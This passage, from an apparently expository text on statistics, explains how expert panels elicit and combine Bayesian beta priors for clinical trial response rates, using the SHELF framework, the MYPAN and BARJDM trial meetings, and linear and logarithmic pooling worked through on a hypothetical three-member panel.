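where pᵢ is the stated probability of a rate below xᵢ, and F(xᵢ) is the probability under the beta curve. Beta(2, 4) gives 26%, 57% and 81%. It misses by at most three percentage points, which is probably less than the expert's own uncertainty about the answers, so the three judgements hang together.

The panel's fourth member expects a response rate near 0.8 or near 0.2 and almost nothing in between. Her mean is 0.50, but after a single response she would lean heavily towards the higher rate and raise it to about 0.70. From these two answers the facilitator would compute a strength of 1.5 and write down Beta(0.75, 0.75) without noticing a problem. A third question, about how likely the rate is to be between 0.4 and 0.6, would reveal the poor fit, because she would say about 2% and the fitted curve gives 17%. Her answers are sound, but she needs a mixture prior instead of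 a single beta to represent them. Heckerman recommends asking further questions about imagined data to check for this.

When a member's answers conflict, the member should decide which to change. In Dstl's quartile procedure, members check whether the true value is as likely to lie between their two quartiles as outside them. For the pessimist, the range to check is 0.11 to 0.27. Members who would much rather bet that the value lies inside their range have set their quartiles too far apart, and can move them closer together before anyone fits a curve.

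After the fit, the facilitator shows the person a feedback plot of the curve, points out its 5th and 95th percentiles, and asks why the proportion is unlikely to fall below the first or above the second. For Beta(3.6, 2.1), these percentiles are 0.30 and 0.91. Someone who had said "most likely 0.70" might well be surprised to have allowed a 5% chance of a rate below 0.30, and would then have to defend that or revise an answer.

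The plot also shows distortions introduced by the software. In one of Dstl's examples, an expert gives a median of 0.30 and quartiles of 0.20 and 0.35, so the belief stretches further below the median than above it. The program selects a symmetric normal curve with mean 0.29 and standard deviation 0.11, whose quartiles are about 0.22 and 0.36. The mean and standard deviation alone would not reveal that the asymmetry had been lost.

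There is some evidence that feedback improves judgement as well as catching slips. Mikkola and colleagues describe a study by van Lenthe (1994) in which 192 subjects used a program that drew their curves and showed the score each assessment would get under a scoring rule (a formula that rewards probabilities according to what turns out to be true). Their assessments were more accurate and better calibrated, meaning their stated probabilities came closer to the actual frequencies. Because the program combined the curves with the scoring, we can't attribute the improvement to the curves alone.

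### Anchoring and overconfidence

Anchoring means starting from a number and adjusting too little. A number that comes from outside shifts the location of the prior. If a facilitator mentions 0.60 before the first question, the answers will tend to be near 0.60. Good practice can mostly prevent that, but it is harder to keep members from anchoring on their own best guess. Someone who has just said 0.35, and must now say how low the rate could be, starts at 0.35 and doesn't go low enough. In the same way, they don't go high enough when asked how high it could be. The two errors roughly cancel in the mean, but both narrow the curve and so make the prior stronger. This is one good reason to ask for the feasible range first, as Dstl's procedures do.

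Overconfidence has the same effect. Falconer, Frank and colleagues (2022), in *Methods for Eliciting Informative Prior Distributions*, report that when researchers asked experts for 95% intervals, as few as 65% of the intervals contained the true value. A 95% interval from a normal curve reaches 1.96 standard deviations either side of the mean, and a 65% interval reaches only 0.93. If Penn's expert were that overconfident, and the interval of 0.17 to 0.56 deserved only 65% confidence, the standard deviation should be about 0.21 instead of 0.10. The mean would still be 0.35, but the strength would fall from 22 to about 4.

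That is a rough calculation from the worst figure, and many experts will do better, but the effect on the posterior is large. If 12 of 20 patients respond, the posterior mean is 0.47 with a prior strength of 22 and 0.56 with a strength of 4. The expert's best guess is the same in both cases, so the difference comes entirely from how sure the expert claimed to be.

Falconer and colleagues also describe a tendency to spread probability evenly over the categories offered, which gives likely categories too little and unlikely ones too much. In the roulette method, a member with this tendency puts chips in bins that should be empty, which makes the prior too weak rather than too strong. Cutting every elicited strength by a standard factor would therefore be a mistake.

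A better correction uses the member's own past estimates. If the true values of many of these are now known, an analyst can model the member's errors and adjust the new answers. Falconer and colleagues call this technique promising, but it is impossible without such a record, and few clinicians have ever written down a 95% interval for a response rate and later checked it.

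## Reaching one prior by discussion

Once every member has a curve, the panel still needs a single prior. It could average the curves by a formula, or the members could talk until they settle on one distribution. The best-known procedure for such a discussion is the Sheffield Elicitation Framework (SHELF), a package of documents, templates and software that Tony O'Hagan and Jeremy Oakley developed at the University of Sheffield.

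### The Sheffield framework step by step

O'Hagan (2019), in *Expert Knowledge Elicitation*, advises organisers to invite four to eight experts who will listen to one another, and to collect the relevant evidence in a dossier before they meet. Each expert reads a draft and adds anything missing. The dossier matters because people give most weight to evidence that comes to mind easily, which is often recent or their own. If the optimist has just treated two patients who recovered, the dossier lists those two alongside everyone else's patients.

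At the meeting, a facilitator trains the experts on a practice question, asks about conflicts of interest, and gets them to agree on exactly what they are estimating. Our panel would have to settle what counts as a response, by what date and in which patients. Otherwise the pessimist and the optimist might be answering different questions. *Better Decision Making in Drug Development Through Adoption of Formal Prior Elicitation* (Dallow, Best and Montague, 2017) describes how the drug company GSK used SHELF for more than 30 studies in 2015 and 2016. At one meeting, about a planned trial in children, an outside expert pointed out that the drug was unlikely to show a benefit in the patients the team had chosen. The group agreed to study a different population and gave their priors for that one.

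Next, each expert answers the facilitator's questions privately, often by giving a feasible range, a median and two quartiles. O'Hagan prefers this to placing chips in bins, because people tend to spread chips too evenly. Dallow and colleagues prefer chips, because some of their experts misunderstood quartiles and produced U-shaped curves that did not resemble their beliefs.

The facilitator fits a curve to each set of answers and shows all the curves to the group. For our panel, the middle half of the pessimist's prior runs from 0.11 to 0.27, the undecided member's from 0.39 to 0.61, and the optimist's from 0.75 to 0.86. These ranges don't overlap, so the members can see at once that they have differences to explain.

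During the discussion, members explain their curves, citing the dossier where they can. An argument counts only once, even if two people make it. The facilitator lets a debate run as long as it produces new ideas, draws in the quieter members, and writes points of agreement and dispute on a flipchart.

The group then has to produce one distribution. The facilitator asks what a rational impartial observer might believe after seeing all the curves and hearing the whole discussion. The facilitator names three values, and the group agrees on the probabilities that the observer would give to a rate above or below each. O'Hagan suggests a low value with perhaps 20% to 30% below it, a high value with about as much above it, and one in between where the answer will be near 40% or 60%. He avoids 50% because it is easy to give that answer without thinking. The facilitator asks for probabilities instead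 of the observer's median because experts asked for that median would probably start haggling over their own.

Finally, the facilitator fits a curve to the three probabilities, points out what it implies, and lets the group revise its answers. A written record gives the arguments without names, so outsiders can judge whether the result is defensible.

### A prior that no member holds

O'Hagan asks of any group prior, "Whose probability distribution is this?" If the panel adopts Beta(4, 4) while the optimist still holds Beta(16, 4), the panel's posterior is not what the optimist should believe. Wilson, Farrow and colleagues (2023), in *Reconciliation of expert priors for quantities and events*, point out that the most widely used methods of combining judgements all produce a distribution that no real person holds. In their view, only the Sheffield method has tried to address this, by attributing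 the distribution to the imaginary observer.

The members need to agree only on the observer's prior. Dallow and colleagues stress that experts should not have to accept it as their own. The optimist can still expect 80% of patients to respond and agree that a fair observer would be less sure.

Slides from a University of Bristol (2013) summer school distinguish three goals a group might have: a political compromise, a census of views, and a rational consensus based on evidence. If our panel wanted a compromise, it might choose a value midway between 0.2 and 0.8 to end the argument. A census would report the three curves side by side. A rational consensus would follow the best evidence, even if the result was close to the pessimist's 0.2. The goal of SHELF is a rational consensus, so a prior in the middle is not necessarily the fair one.

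However, nobody can check what an imaginary observer believes. Two sensible groups could hear the same arguments and attribute different priors to the observer, and neither could prove the other wrong. Imagining an observer works better as a way to help people set aside their own stake in the outcome than as a way to find a uniquely correct prior. It is most useful when someone outside the group, such as a funder or a regulator, needs a starting point and is willing to adopt the observer's prior. The prior and posterior then represent a real person's beliefs.

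### Delphi rounds and nominal groups

In the Delphi method, the experts never have to meet. Wilson and colleagues describe a version for probability distributions. Each expert fills in a survey with a lowest and a highest plausible value, three quantiles, and their reasons. In the next round, everyone sees the others' numbers and reasons without names, and may revise their own. The process ends after a fixed number of rounds, usually two or three, or when nobody changes an answer. The organisers then average the experts' distributions with equal weights, so Delphi still relies on a formula, and the experts don't have to agree on the result.

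Anonymity protects a junior doctor who disagrees with a professor. But it also means that experts can't easily question one another, and the organisers may not notice that someone has misunderstood the task. O'Hagan reports that the European Food Safety Authority's first attempt at this kind of Delphi failed because the experts had either not read or not fully understood the emailed instructions.

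In the nominal group technique, members meet, write down their answers privately, take turns explaining them, and can then change them. The IDEA protocol (investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate) borrows from both methods. As *Eliciting improved quantitative judgements using the IDEA protocol* describes it, experts make individual estimates, discuss them as a group and revise them individually, and then the organisers combine the revised estimates.

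There is little evidence that any of these methods is clearly more accurate than the others. In *Comparing face-to-face meetings, nominal groups, Delphi and prediction markets*, Graefe and Armstrong (2011) gave 227 participants ten factual questions with percentage answers, with 11 groups using each method. Overall, accuracy did not differ significantly between the methods, though Delphi groups did as well as ordinary meetings on eight questions and better on two. Participants still preferred talking in person to communicating by computer. But group members had no separate knowledge to share, which is the main reason for bringing specialists together. They also gave only single estimates, so the experiment can't show which method best represents uncertainty.

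### The MYPAN meeting

Childhood polyarteritis nodosa is a severe inflammation of the blood vessels that affects about one child in a million. Doctors had treated it with cyclophosphamide for 35 years, although the drug can cause infertility and cancer. They expected a newer drug, mycophenolate mofetil, to be safer and almost as effective. A conventional trial to test this would have needed 513 patients on each drug and well over 30 years. The MYPAN trial's investigators thought they could recruit 40 patients in four years, so they planned a Bayesian trial and held a two-day meeting to set the prior. Hampson, Whitehead and colleagues set out the statistics in *Bayesian methods for the design and interpretation of clinical trials* (2014) and describe the meeting in *Elicitation of Expert Prior Opinion* (2015).

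Fifteen specialists attended, from several branches of medicine and from across the European Union and Turkey. The organisers chose discussion over a formula because they expected the group to trust some members more than others on certain points, and this trust would be hard to express as weights. They also decided against keeping several priors because that would have led to several posteriors and no clear conclusion.

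The training used a glass jar of 60 wooden blocks, some pink and some black. After a brief look, each specialist named the most likely proportion of pink blocks and a value they were 75% sure the true proportion exceeded. Software turned the answers into a prior and displayed its effective sample size. Four volunteers then each drew five blocks from a bag and put them back, while the group watched the posterior change. The exercise let the specialists practise the two questions they were about to answer about remission, without any medical opinions at stake.

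The specialists then filled in a questionnaire privately. Two questions were about the remission rate within six months on cyclophosphamide, two were about how the drugs compared, and two more were a check on the other answers. A statistician met each specialist alone, showed them the fitted curves, and let them change their answers until the curves matched their beliefs.

When the group came back together, the specialists with the most extreme views explained theirs first. Expert A thought the most likely remission rate on cyclophosphamide was 0.65 and was 75% sure the rate exceeded 0.45. Expert B's corresponding figures were 0.80 and 0.55 (the 2014 paper gives 0.85 and 0.65). They disagreed much more about whether mycophenolate was the better drug, which Expert A gave a 63% chance and Expert B 10%. Some specialists changed their answers because they had misread a question, and others because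 their colleagues had persuaded them.

A facilitator then took the means and medians of the revised answers and asked whether the resulting curves could represent the group. Starting from an average risked anchoring the discussion, as any starting number does. But the specialists moved away from it and chose to be less certain when they saw how many patients their opinion about the difference between the drugs was worth (its effective sample size). Even after that change, their opinion was worth 39 patients on each drug.

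The organisers also showed how hypothetical results would change the group's beliefs. They supposed that 14 of 20 patients went into remission on cyclophosphamide, and 14, 12 or 10 of 20 on mycophenolate. This let the specialists see whether their prior was too strong for a small trial to shift. The specialists had the night to think it over, and a majority agreed on the final answers the next morning.

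For cyclophosphamide, the group settled on the Beta(3.6, 2.1) prior from the previous section, which peaks at 0.70 and has a 90% interval from 0.30 to 0.91. This prior carries about as much information as data from five patients. Updating it with only the invented 14 remissions in 20 patients would give Beta(17.6, 8.1), which also peaks at 0.70 but has a standard deviation of 0.09 instead of 0.19.

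Nobody had ever run a clinical trial in children with this disease, and doctors' memories of patients treated in different ways are weak evidence about the remission rate in a trial. Five patients may therefore be a reasonable number, even though the fifteen specialists together would have seen seven or more cases a year. To qualify for the meeting, each had to have seen at least one case every two years on average.

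### Seventy patients discounted to twelve

On the second day, the organisers introduced MYCYC, a finished but unpublished trial of the same two drugs in 140 patients with a related disease, ANCA-associated vasculitis. Only eight of the patients were children. The specialists heard about the design and the patients, but not the results, and then judged how similar the remission rates in the two trials would be. As a group, they estimated a 55% chance that the rate on cyclophosphamide was higher among the MYCYC patients, and a 25% chance that it was more than ten percentage points higher among the MYPAN patients.

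The organisers revealed the trial's results only after the specialists had judged its relevance. In the trial, 52 of 70 patients on cyclophosphamide and 51 of 70 on mycophenolate had gone into remission. Whether the specialists liked these results could not influence their first judgements, but it could influence the revisions that the organisers then invited.

The group doubted that the 70 cyclophosphamide patients were fully relevant, so they counted as only about 12 patients in its prior. The prior's effective sample size rose from 5 to 17, the most likely rate moved from 0.70 to 0.74, and the 90% interval narrowed to between 0.51 and 0.86. If the group had treated the 70 patients as fully relevant, it would have added 52 successes and 18 failures to its prior and reached Beta(55.6, 20.1), with an effective sample size of about 76.

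The size of the discount depended heavily on the two answers about similarity. Hampson and colleagues calculate that answers of 50% and 45%, which express almost complete uncertainty about relevance, would have left the effective sample size at five, so MYCYC would have added practically nothing.

The group again looked at invented results for MYPAN: 14 remissions in 20 patients on each drug, 14 in 20 on cyclophosphamide against 7 in 20 on mycophenolate, and 7 in 10 on each drug. The specialists could have discarded the MYCYC data at this stage, but they kept them and adopted the updated curves as their consensus priors.

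A later review, *Update in the Management of ANCA-Associated Vasculitis*, gives lower remission rates for MYCYC, 61% on cyclophosphamide and 67% on mycophenolate, than the 74% and 73% that the group saw. With the same discount, a rate of 61% would have put the prior mean for cyclophosphamide near 0.62 instead of 0.70. A group that uses unpublished results should therefore record the figures it saw, so that someone can redo the calculation if those figures change.

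### The outcome of the MYPAN trial

The trial recruited 11 patients instead of 40. According to the EU Clinical Trials Register's *An Open Label Randomised Controlled Trial of Mycophenolate Mofetil Versus Cyclophosphamide* (2021), eight of the participating sites recruited nobody. Brogan, Arch and colleagues (2021), in *Mycophenolate mofetil versus cyclophosphamide for remission induction*, report the results, which stand here beside the priors from the meeting:

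| Drug | Prior: most likely rate (90% interval) | Remissions in the trial | Posterior: most likely rate (90% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyclophosphamide | 74% (51–86%) | 4 of 5 | 75% (57–86%) |
| Mycophenolate | 71% (45–85%) | 4 of 6 | 71% (51–83%) |

The most likely remission rates barely changed, and the intervals became six and eight percentage points narrower. Brogan and colleagues conclude that the two drugs have similar remission rates, but the specialists already believed that before the first patient joined. For cyclophosphamide, the posterior contains roughly 22 patients' worth of information: 5 from the specialists' opinions, 12 from MYCYC, and only 5 from MYPAN.

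The match between prior and posterior is therefore weak evidence that the prior was right. A beta distribution with the same mean and standard deviation as the updated cyclophosphamide prior is about Beta(11.5, 4.9). With 4 remissions in 5 patients, the posterior peaks at 0.75, in line with the published figure. With only 2 in 5 (40%), it would still peak at 0.64. The 2015 paper said the prior was not strong enough to override contradictory evidence. That was reasonable when the investigators expected 20 patients on each drug, but with only five, the prior had more than three times the weight of the data.

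### BARJDM and other trials

In August 2023, ten British consultants followed the MYPAN template to set a prior for BARJDM, a trial in juvenile dermatomyositis, a rare disease of the muscles and skin. The trial will give baricitinib to 20 patients and methotrexate, the standard treatment, to 10. After the first day, the group thought the most likely response rates were 0.23 on methotrexate and 0.41 on baricitinib (Papadopoulou, Martin and colleagues, 2024, *Elicitation of expert prior opinion to design the BARJDM trial*).

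The next morning, the organisers presented published reports on 176 patients who had taken drugs of the same type as baricitinib. The consultants left methotrexate at 0.23 and raised baricitinib to 0.55. All ten agreed to both versions, although the organisers would have accepted 80% agreement on the final one.

The prior's effective sample size fell from 30 to 22 even though the consultants had seen more evidence. Papadopoulou and colleagues say the final figure reflects understandable uncertainty about a drug with little evidence behind it. The form of the questions may also have contributed to the fall. The group had to state the probability that the odds ratio (the odds of response on baricitinib divided by the odds on methotrexate) was above 1, and the probability that it was above 2. Overnight, the answers rose from 87% to 90% and from 60% to 70%. The gap between them, which is the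 probability of an odds ratio between 1 and 2, shrank from 27 to 20 points, so the fitted curve became wider. People who are already close to 90% on one question have little room to go higher, so greater optimism can look like greater uncertainty. A facilitator who sees the effective sample size fall should ask whether the group meant it to.

In *Comparing Methods of Expert Elicitation for Treatment Effect or Borrowing Parameters*, Morgan, Wason and colleagues (2025) found 41 publications in which researchers elicited expert opinion for clinical trials. More than half used some form of SHELF, but only 12 reached a group prior through discussion, while 17 pooled the individual priors mathematically. Many teams must therefore have used parts of SHELF without its final step.

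Eight of the 14 publications on rare diseases used discussion, compared with 4 of the other 27. The prior has the most influence in rare diseases because the trials are small. Teams working on rare diseases also reported training their experts more often, in 12 of 14 publications compared with 10 of 27.

### How discussion can distort a prior

The most familiar worry is that one forceful member, whose judgement may be no better than anyone else's, will talk the others round. *Predicting and reasoning about replicability using structured groups* cites evidence that more confident individuals are no more accurate on average. Private answers offer some protection because the facilitator can compare them with the final prior to see whether the group moved towards its loudest member without a good argument.

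Deference is harder to notice, since a junior member who gives way to a senior one may stay quiet. O'Hagan advises organisers not to invite anyone who would naturally defer to another participant. If a very senior expert is unlikely to listen, he suggests asking for that person's views in writing. Anonymity is a stronger safeguard. *Bioengineering horizon scan 2020* used the IDEA protocol, kept all scores anonymous and did not seek consensus, to avoid peer pressure. The MYPAN specialists explained their answers aloud, so they did not have this protection.

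Members may also agree to a prior only because they want the meeting to end. O'Hagan says that in his experience experts have always agreed on what the impartial observer would believe. That may show that the device works, but we would also expect agreement from tired people who no longer have to defend the answer as their own. Some groups at GSK failed to agree, because members couldn't put their own beliefs aside or had good reasons to differ. The facilitators then recorded two or more priors and the reasons for each, which Dallow and colleagues say was very helpful to the company's decision makers.

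Another risk is groupthink, in which members raise only ideas that everyone will accept and so become too sure of the result. O'Hagan's test is to compare the uncertainty in the group's prior with the spread of the private answers. The facilitator should object if the group is more certain than that spread supports and nothing in the discussion justifies the extra certainty.

O'Hagan gives an example from a meeting he ran, where five experts estimated how much the rate of long-term illness among people aged 85 and over would change by 2035. The group gave a 20% chance to a rise of more than 4%, although only one expert had privately put the chance below 25%. He challenged the figure and the experts had reasons for keeping it, but the written record left this out. He accepts that readers will rightly wonder whether the judgement is defensible.

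Discussion doesn't always make groups more certain. The MYPAN specialists became less sure about the difference between the drugs when they saw the effective sample size, and the BARJDM group's first prior was less certain than its members' own priors. *A Comparison of Prior Elicitation Aggregation using the Classical Method and SHELF* (Williams, Wilson and Wilson, 2020) examined one trial elicitation, in which SHELF did better than the individual experts and two kinds of weighted average.

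Discussion is least likely to correct a bias that the whole group shares. Dallow and colleagues found that experts sometimes describe the effect they hope to see instead of the one they expect, especially when data are scarce. Many of the people who know a drug best also work on it or treat patients who need it. GSK's facilitators try to include some experts from outside the project, and they show the group how often drugs at the same stage of development have succeeded.

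### How the panel could reach Beta(4, 4)

Suppose our panel follows the Sheffield procedure. The dossier shows that the pessimist relied on a study of severely ill patients, and the optimist on a clinic that chose patients who were likely to do well. The undecided member points out that the new trial will include few patients of either kind. The other two keep their own opinions but accept that an impartial observer would discount both sources.

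The facilitator asks what this observer would believe. The members agree on a 20% chance that the response rate is below 0.35, a 60% chance that it is below 0.55, and a 20% chance that it is above 0.65. Beta(4, 4) gives 20%, 61% and 20%, so the panel adopts it.

The consensus prior has a strength of 8, lower than that of any member's own prior. This is reasonable because the members disagree. The pessimist is almost certain that the rate is below one half, and the optimist is almost certain that it is above. At least one of them is badly mistaken, and an observer who can't tell which should be less certain than either. A stronger prior would have made sense if the three members had agreed about the rate and had separate evidence for it.

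The panel may still be overconfident by O'Hagan's test, though. The members' means of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8 have a standard deviation of 0.24, compared with 0.17 for the consensus prior, Beta(4, 4). Under that prior, there is only a 3% chance that the rate is below 0.2 and the same chance that it is above 0.8, yet the pessimist puts more than half of the probability below 0.2 and the optimist puts more than half above 0.8.

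By adopting Beta(4, 4), the panel therefore takes the position that the evidence for both extremes is weak. The mismatch between the earlier patients and the new ones could justify that position. Without such a reason, the facilitator should press for a wider prior, such as Beta(1.6, 1.6), whose standard deviation matches the spread of the three means. The panel should write down its reason, because nobody could work it out later from a = 4 and b = 4.

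## Combining several priors by formula

A panel that cannot meet or fails to agree can still use a formula to combine its members' priors into one. This is quicker than a discussion, and anyone can repeat the calculation. But the common formulas can give very different priors because they are based on different assumptions about how much the members' knowledge overlaps.

### Three rules applied to the panel

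The linear pool is a weighted average of the members' densities:

f(θ) = w₁f₁(θ) + w₂f₂(θ) + w₃f₃(θ)

The weights add up to one. The result is the prior of someone who picks a member at random, with those weights as the probabilities, and believes whatever that member believes. With equal weights the panel's pool has a mean of 0.50, the average of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8. The formula that Penn gives for its variance can be split into two parts:

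variance = average of the members' variances + variance of the members' means = 0.015 + 0.060 = 0.075

The standard deviation is therefore 0.274, and four fifths of the variance comes from disagreement between the members. This pool is a mixture rather than a beta, and its curve has one peak near 0.14 and a higher one near 0.83, with a fairly flat stretch between them. The beta with the same mean and standard deviation is about Beta(1.17, 1.17), which is almost uniform.

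The logarithmic pool is a weighted geometric average, rescaled so that its area is one:

f(θ) ∝ f₁(θ)^w₁ × f₂(θ)^w₂ × f₃(θ)^w₃

The symbol ∝ means "proportional to". Raising θᵃ⁻¹ to the power w gives θ to the power w(a − 1), and multiplying the three results adds their exponents. Since the weights sum to one, the total exponent is the weighted average of the a's, minus one. The b's combine the same way. *Choosing the weights for the logarithmic pooling of probability distributions* (de Carvalho, Villela and colleagues, 2015) uses this result to combine beta priors. For the panel, a is (2 + 5 + 16)/3 and b is (8 + 5 + 4)/3, so the pool is Beta(7.67, 5.67).

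The third rule adds the hyperparameters instead of averaging them, which gives the panel Beta(23, 17). It goes back to Winkler, who compared formulas with feedback and group discussion in *The Consensus of Subjective Probability Distributions* (1968).

| Rule | Pooled prior | Mean | Standard deviation | Strength |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear pool | mixture of the three priors | 0.500 | 0.274 | no a + b |
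| Logarithmic pool | Beta(7.67, 5.67) | 0.575 | 0.131 | 13.3 |
| Adding | Beta(23, 17) | 0.575 | 0.077 | 40 |

### Separate evidence and shared evidence

Suppose three doctors each hold a Beta(5, 5) prior. If each has treated ten patients of her own and seen five respond, the group has data on thirty patients, and adding the parameters correctly gives Beta(15, 15). If all three have read the same report on ten patients, the group has data on only those ten. Averaging the parameters then correctly leaves the prior at Beta(5, 5), while adding them would count the report three times. The three priors are identical in both cases, so the group can't tell from the priors alone which rule to use.

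The same distinction applies to a single yes-or-no event, for which logarithmic pooling averages the log-odds. The odds are the probability that the event happens divided by the probability that it doesn't. Neyman, in *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024), considers experts who start from a common prior and then receive different evidence. Each expert's log-odds are those of the prior plus a term for the strength of her evidence, so the pool is what someone would believe after receiving evidence of average strength. If two doctors start at 50% and each receives a test result that raises her to 80%, the pool stays at 80%. But if the two results are independent, someone who saw both would have odds of 4 × 4 = 16, or a probability of 94%.

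Most groups fall somewhere in between. Jacobs (1995), in *Methods for Combining Experts' Probability Assessments*, shows that m experts whose opinions depend on one another are worth k independent experts, where k is at most m. In a simple case, all the experts' estimates have errors of the same size, and every pair of errors has the same correlation ρ. Then

k = m/[1 + (m − 1)ρ]

and k can never exceed 1/ρ, however many experts the group recruits. Correlations can be high in practice. Williams and colleagues cite a review by Wilson (2017) in which 93% of the elicitation studies had correlations between experts of 0.67 or more. At 0.67, three experts are worth about 1.3. For the panel, this suggests a strength of about 17, much closer to the 13.3 of the logarithmic pool than to the 40 that comes from adding.

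Adding also assumes that all the evidence is about the same θ. The panel's priors would correspond to samples with 2 responses in 10 patients, 5 in 10 and 16 in 20. If one response rate applied to all three samples, differences this large would occur less than 1% of the time, according to a standard chi-squared test. The samples more likely came from different kinds of patients, as the panel's discussion suggested. Beta(23, 17) does not reflect these differences. Its 95% interval runs from about 0.42 to 0.72, which excludes the best guesses of both the pessimist and the optimist.

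Adding the three members' parameters causes a smaller error if they all started from the uniform prior. Each member's parameters then include one success and one failure that nobody observed, and the sum counts these three times. Counting them only once gives the correct sum, Beta(21, 15).

### Why the logarithmic pool leans toward the confident member

The two pools start from the same weights but have different means, 0.50 and 0.575. In the logarithmic pool, a member's influence on the mean depends on the strength of that member's prior as well as on the weight. With equal weights,

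mean = (2 + 5 + 16)/(10 + 10 + 20) = ¼ × 0.2 + ¼ × 0.5 + ½ × 0.8 = 0.575

The optimist's prior has a strength of 20, so it counts as much as the other two together in the logarithmic pool. If the optimist held Beta(160, 40) instead, with the same best guess but ten times the strength, the logarithmic pool's mean would rise to 0.76, while the linear pool's would stay at 0.50.

This happens because the logarithmic pool multiplies the members' curves. At θ = 0.2 the pessimist's curve has a height of 3.0 and the optimist's about 0.0000003. The average of the three heights is still 1.14, but the tiny factor makes the product tiny, and even after rescaling the logarithmic pool has a height of only 0.05. The linear pool puts 19% of its probability below 0.2, compared with less than 0.2% for the logarithmic pool. A member who is sure enough that a value is wrong can therefore come close to vetoing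 it. Carvalho, Villela and colleagues (2023), in *Bayesian Inference for the Weights in Logarithmic Pooling*, describe the extreme case, in which one expert is certain of a single value and the pool becomes certain of it too, whatever the weights.

This is reasonable if the optimist is confident because of better evidence. But people tend to give intervals that are too narrow, which gives them more influence in the logarithmic pool. A panel that wants each member's best guess to count equally can set the weights in inverse proportion to the strengths. For this panel the weights are 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2, and the pool is Beta(6, 6), with a mean of 0.50.

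Williams and colleagues point out another problem when the members' curves barely overlap. If the panel had only the pessimist and the optimist, their logarithmic pool would be Beta(9, 6), which gives a 58% chance to a rate between 0.40 and 0.65. The pessimist gives that range about 7%, and the optimist about 6%. The logarithmic pool favors rates that both members consider possible but neither expects. The linear pool keeps a separate peak for each member and gives the middle range about 6%.

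The shape of the linear pool can be hard to accept too. For one proportion in their study, Williams and colleagues obtained a linear pool that favoured values around 0.8 and around 1 but gave little probability to values around 0.9, and they could think of no practical reason for anyone to believe this. Carvalho and colleagues prove that the logarithmic pool avoids this problem for a large class of single-peaked curves, including any beta with a and b of at least 1.

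Before choosing a rule, the panel can measure how much its curves overlap. Penn's software uses the Bhattacharyya coefficient, which is 0 for curves with no overlap and 1 for identical ones. For this panel, the coefficient is 0.56 between the pessimist and the undecided member, 0.47 between the undecided member and the optimist, and only 0.06 between the pessimist and the optimist. Penn warns that pooling priors with a low coefficient may hide a real disagreement, which the group should report separately.

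### Pooling before or after the data

When 12 of 20 patients respond, the panel could update its pooled prior, or each member could update separately and the panel could pool the three posteriors. If the two orders lead to different answers, the group's conclusion depends on whether its statistician applied the pooling formula before or after updating.

With the logarithmic pool, updating before or after pooling gives the same result. Updating the pooled prior adds 12 to 7.67 and 8 to 5.67, which gives Beta(19.67, 13.67). The members' own posteriors are Beta(14, 16), Beta(17, 13) and Beta(28, 12), and averaging their hyperparameters also gives Beta(19.67, 13.67). The results match because each posterior contains the likelihood once, and pooling raises the three copies to powers that add up to one, so the pooled posterior also contains the likelihood once.

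Statisticians call this property external Bayesianity. RAND's *Externally Bayesian Groups* introduced the idea behind it as an axiom of group rationality, which holds that a group's decisions should look to an outsider like those of a single Bayesian. Genest's *A Characterization Theorem for Externally Bayesian Groups* (1984) proved that, under certain regularity conditions, the logarithmic pool is the only formula with this property. The theorem assumes that the members agree on the likelihood, so the guarantee would no longer apply if the optimist thought some of the twenty results were unreliable and the pessimist did not.

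The adding rule fails the test badly. If the panel adds the three priors and then updates, it gets Beta(35, 25). If it adds the three posteriors, it gets Beta(59, 41), which counts the twenty patients three times. Anyone who uses this rule therefore has to apply it before the members see the common data.

For the linear pool, the average of the three posterior means is (0.467 + 0.567 + 0.700)/3 = 0.578. To update the mixture itself, we multiply it by the likelihood:

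f(θ) × p(y | θ) = w₁f₁(θ)p(y | θ) + w₂f₂(θ)p(y | θ) + w₃f₃(θ)p(y | θ)

By Bayes' theorem, each fᵢ(θ)p(y | θ) equals pᵢ(y) times member i's own posterior. Here pᵢ(y) is the probability that the member's prior gave to the observed count before anyone had seen it. The updated pool is therefore a mixture of the three posteriors, with new weights:

new wᵢ = wᵢpᵢ(y)/[w₁p₁(y) + w₂p₂(y) + w₃p₃(y)]

For a beta prior, the predictive probability is

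pᵢ(y) = C(n, y) × B(aᵢ + y, bᵢ + n − y)/B(aᵢ, bᵢ)

where B(a, b) = Γ(a)Γ(b)/Γ(a + b). For the pessimist this is 125,970 × 72 × 13! × 15!/29!, or 0.0084. The initial weights are equal, so they cancel, and each new weight is the member's predictive probability divided by the sum of all three.

| Member | Probability given to 12 in 20 | New weight | Posterior mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pessimist | 0.0084 | 0.06 | 0.467 |
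| Undecided | 0.0900 | 0.64 | 0.567 |
| Optimist | 0.0416 | 0.30 | 0.700 |

The mean of the updated mixture is 0.600, compared with 0.578 if we average the posteriors. The result was unlikely under the pessimist's prior, so that prior lost most of its weight. The two methods differ more on the panel's original question, which was whether more than half of all patients would respond. The probability of that is 71% if we average the posteriors and 81% if we update the mixture.

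If the linear pool is the group's prior, Bayes' theorem requires the new weights. Averaging the posteriors with the old weights ignores the evidence in the data about whose prior was better. The strength of that evidence depends on how different the priors were. De Carvalho and colleagues analyse four experts whose priors for the survival probability of a piece of equipment have means of 0.95, 0.80, 0.90 and 0.70. The equipment survived 9 of 10 trials, and the experts' priors had given this result probabilities of 0.237, 0.211, 0.256 and 0.163. In a linear pool, equal weights would change only from 0.25 each to 0.27, 0.24, 0.30 and 0.19.

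An analyst can also estimate the weights in a logarithmic pool from the data by treating them as unknown and giving them a prior. De Carvalho and colleagues tried this with the same four experts, and the average weights were 0.26, 0.24, 0.26 and 0.23, so ten trials hardly distinguished the experts.

### What the linear pool keeps

The linear pool has a property called marginalisation. If A and B cannot both happen, and C is the event that either one happens, the group can pool the members' probabilities of A and B separately and add the results, or pool their probabilities of C directly. The linear pool gives the same answer both ways, but the logarithmic pool generally does not.

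Suppose two doctors agree that a patient has a 50% chance of responding. One expects nearly all responses to be partial, and gives 49% to a partial response and 1% to a full one. The other reverses these figures. The logarithmic pool takes geometric averages, which are 0.50 for no response, 0.07 for a partial response and 0.07 for a full one. After rescaling, the chance of any response is 0.14/0.64, or 22%. If the doctors had pooled only their probabilities that the patient would respond, the result would have been 50%. Pooling the three outcomes lowers that figure because each kind of response seemed very unlikely to one of the doctors.

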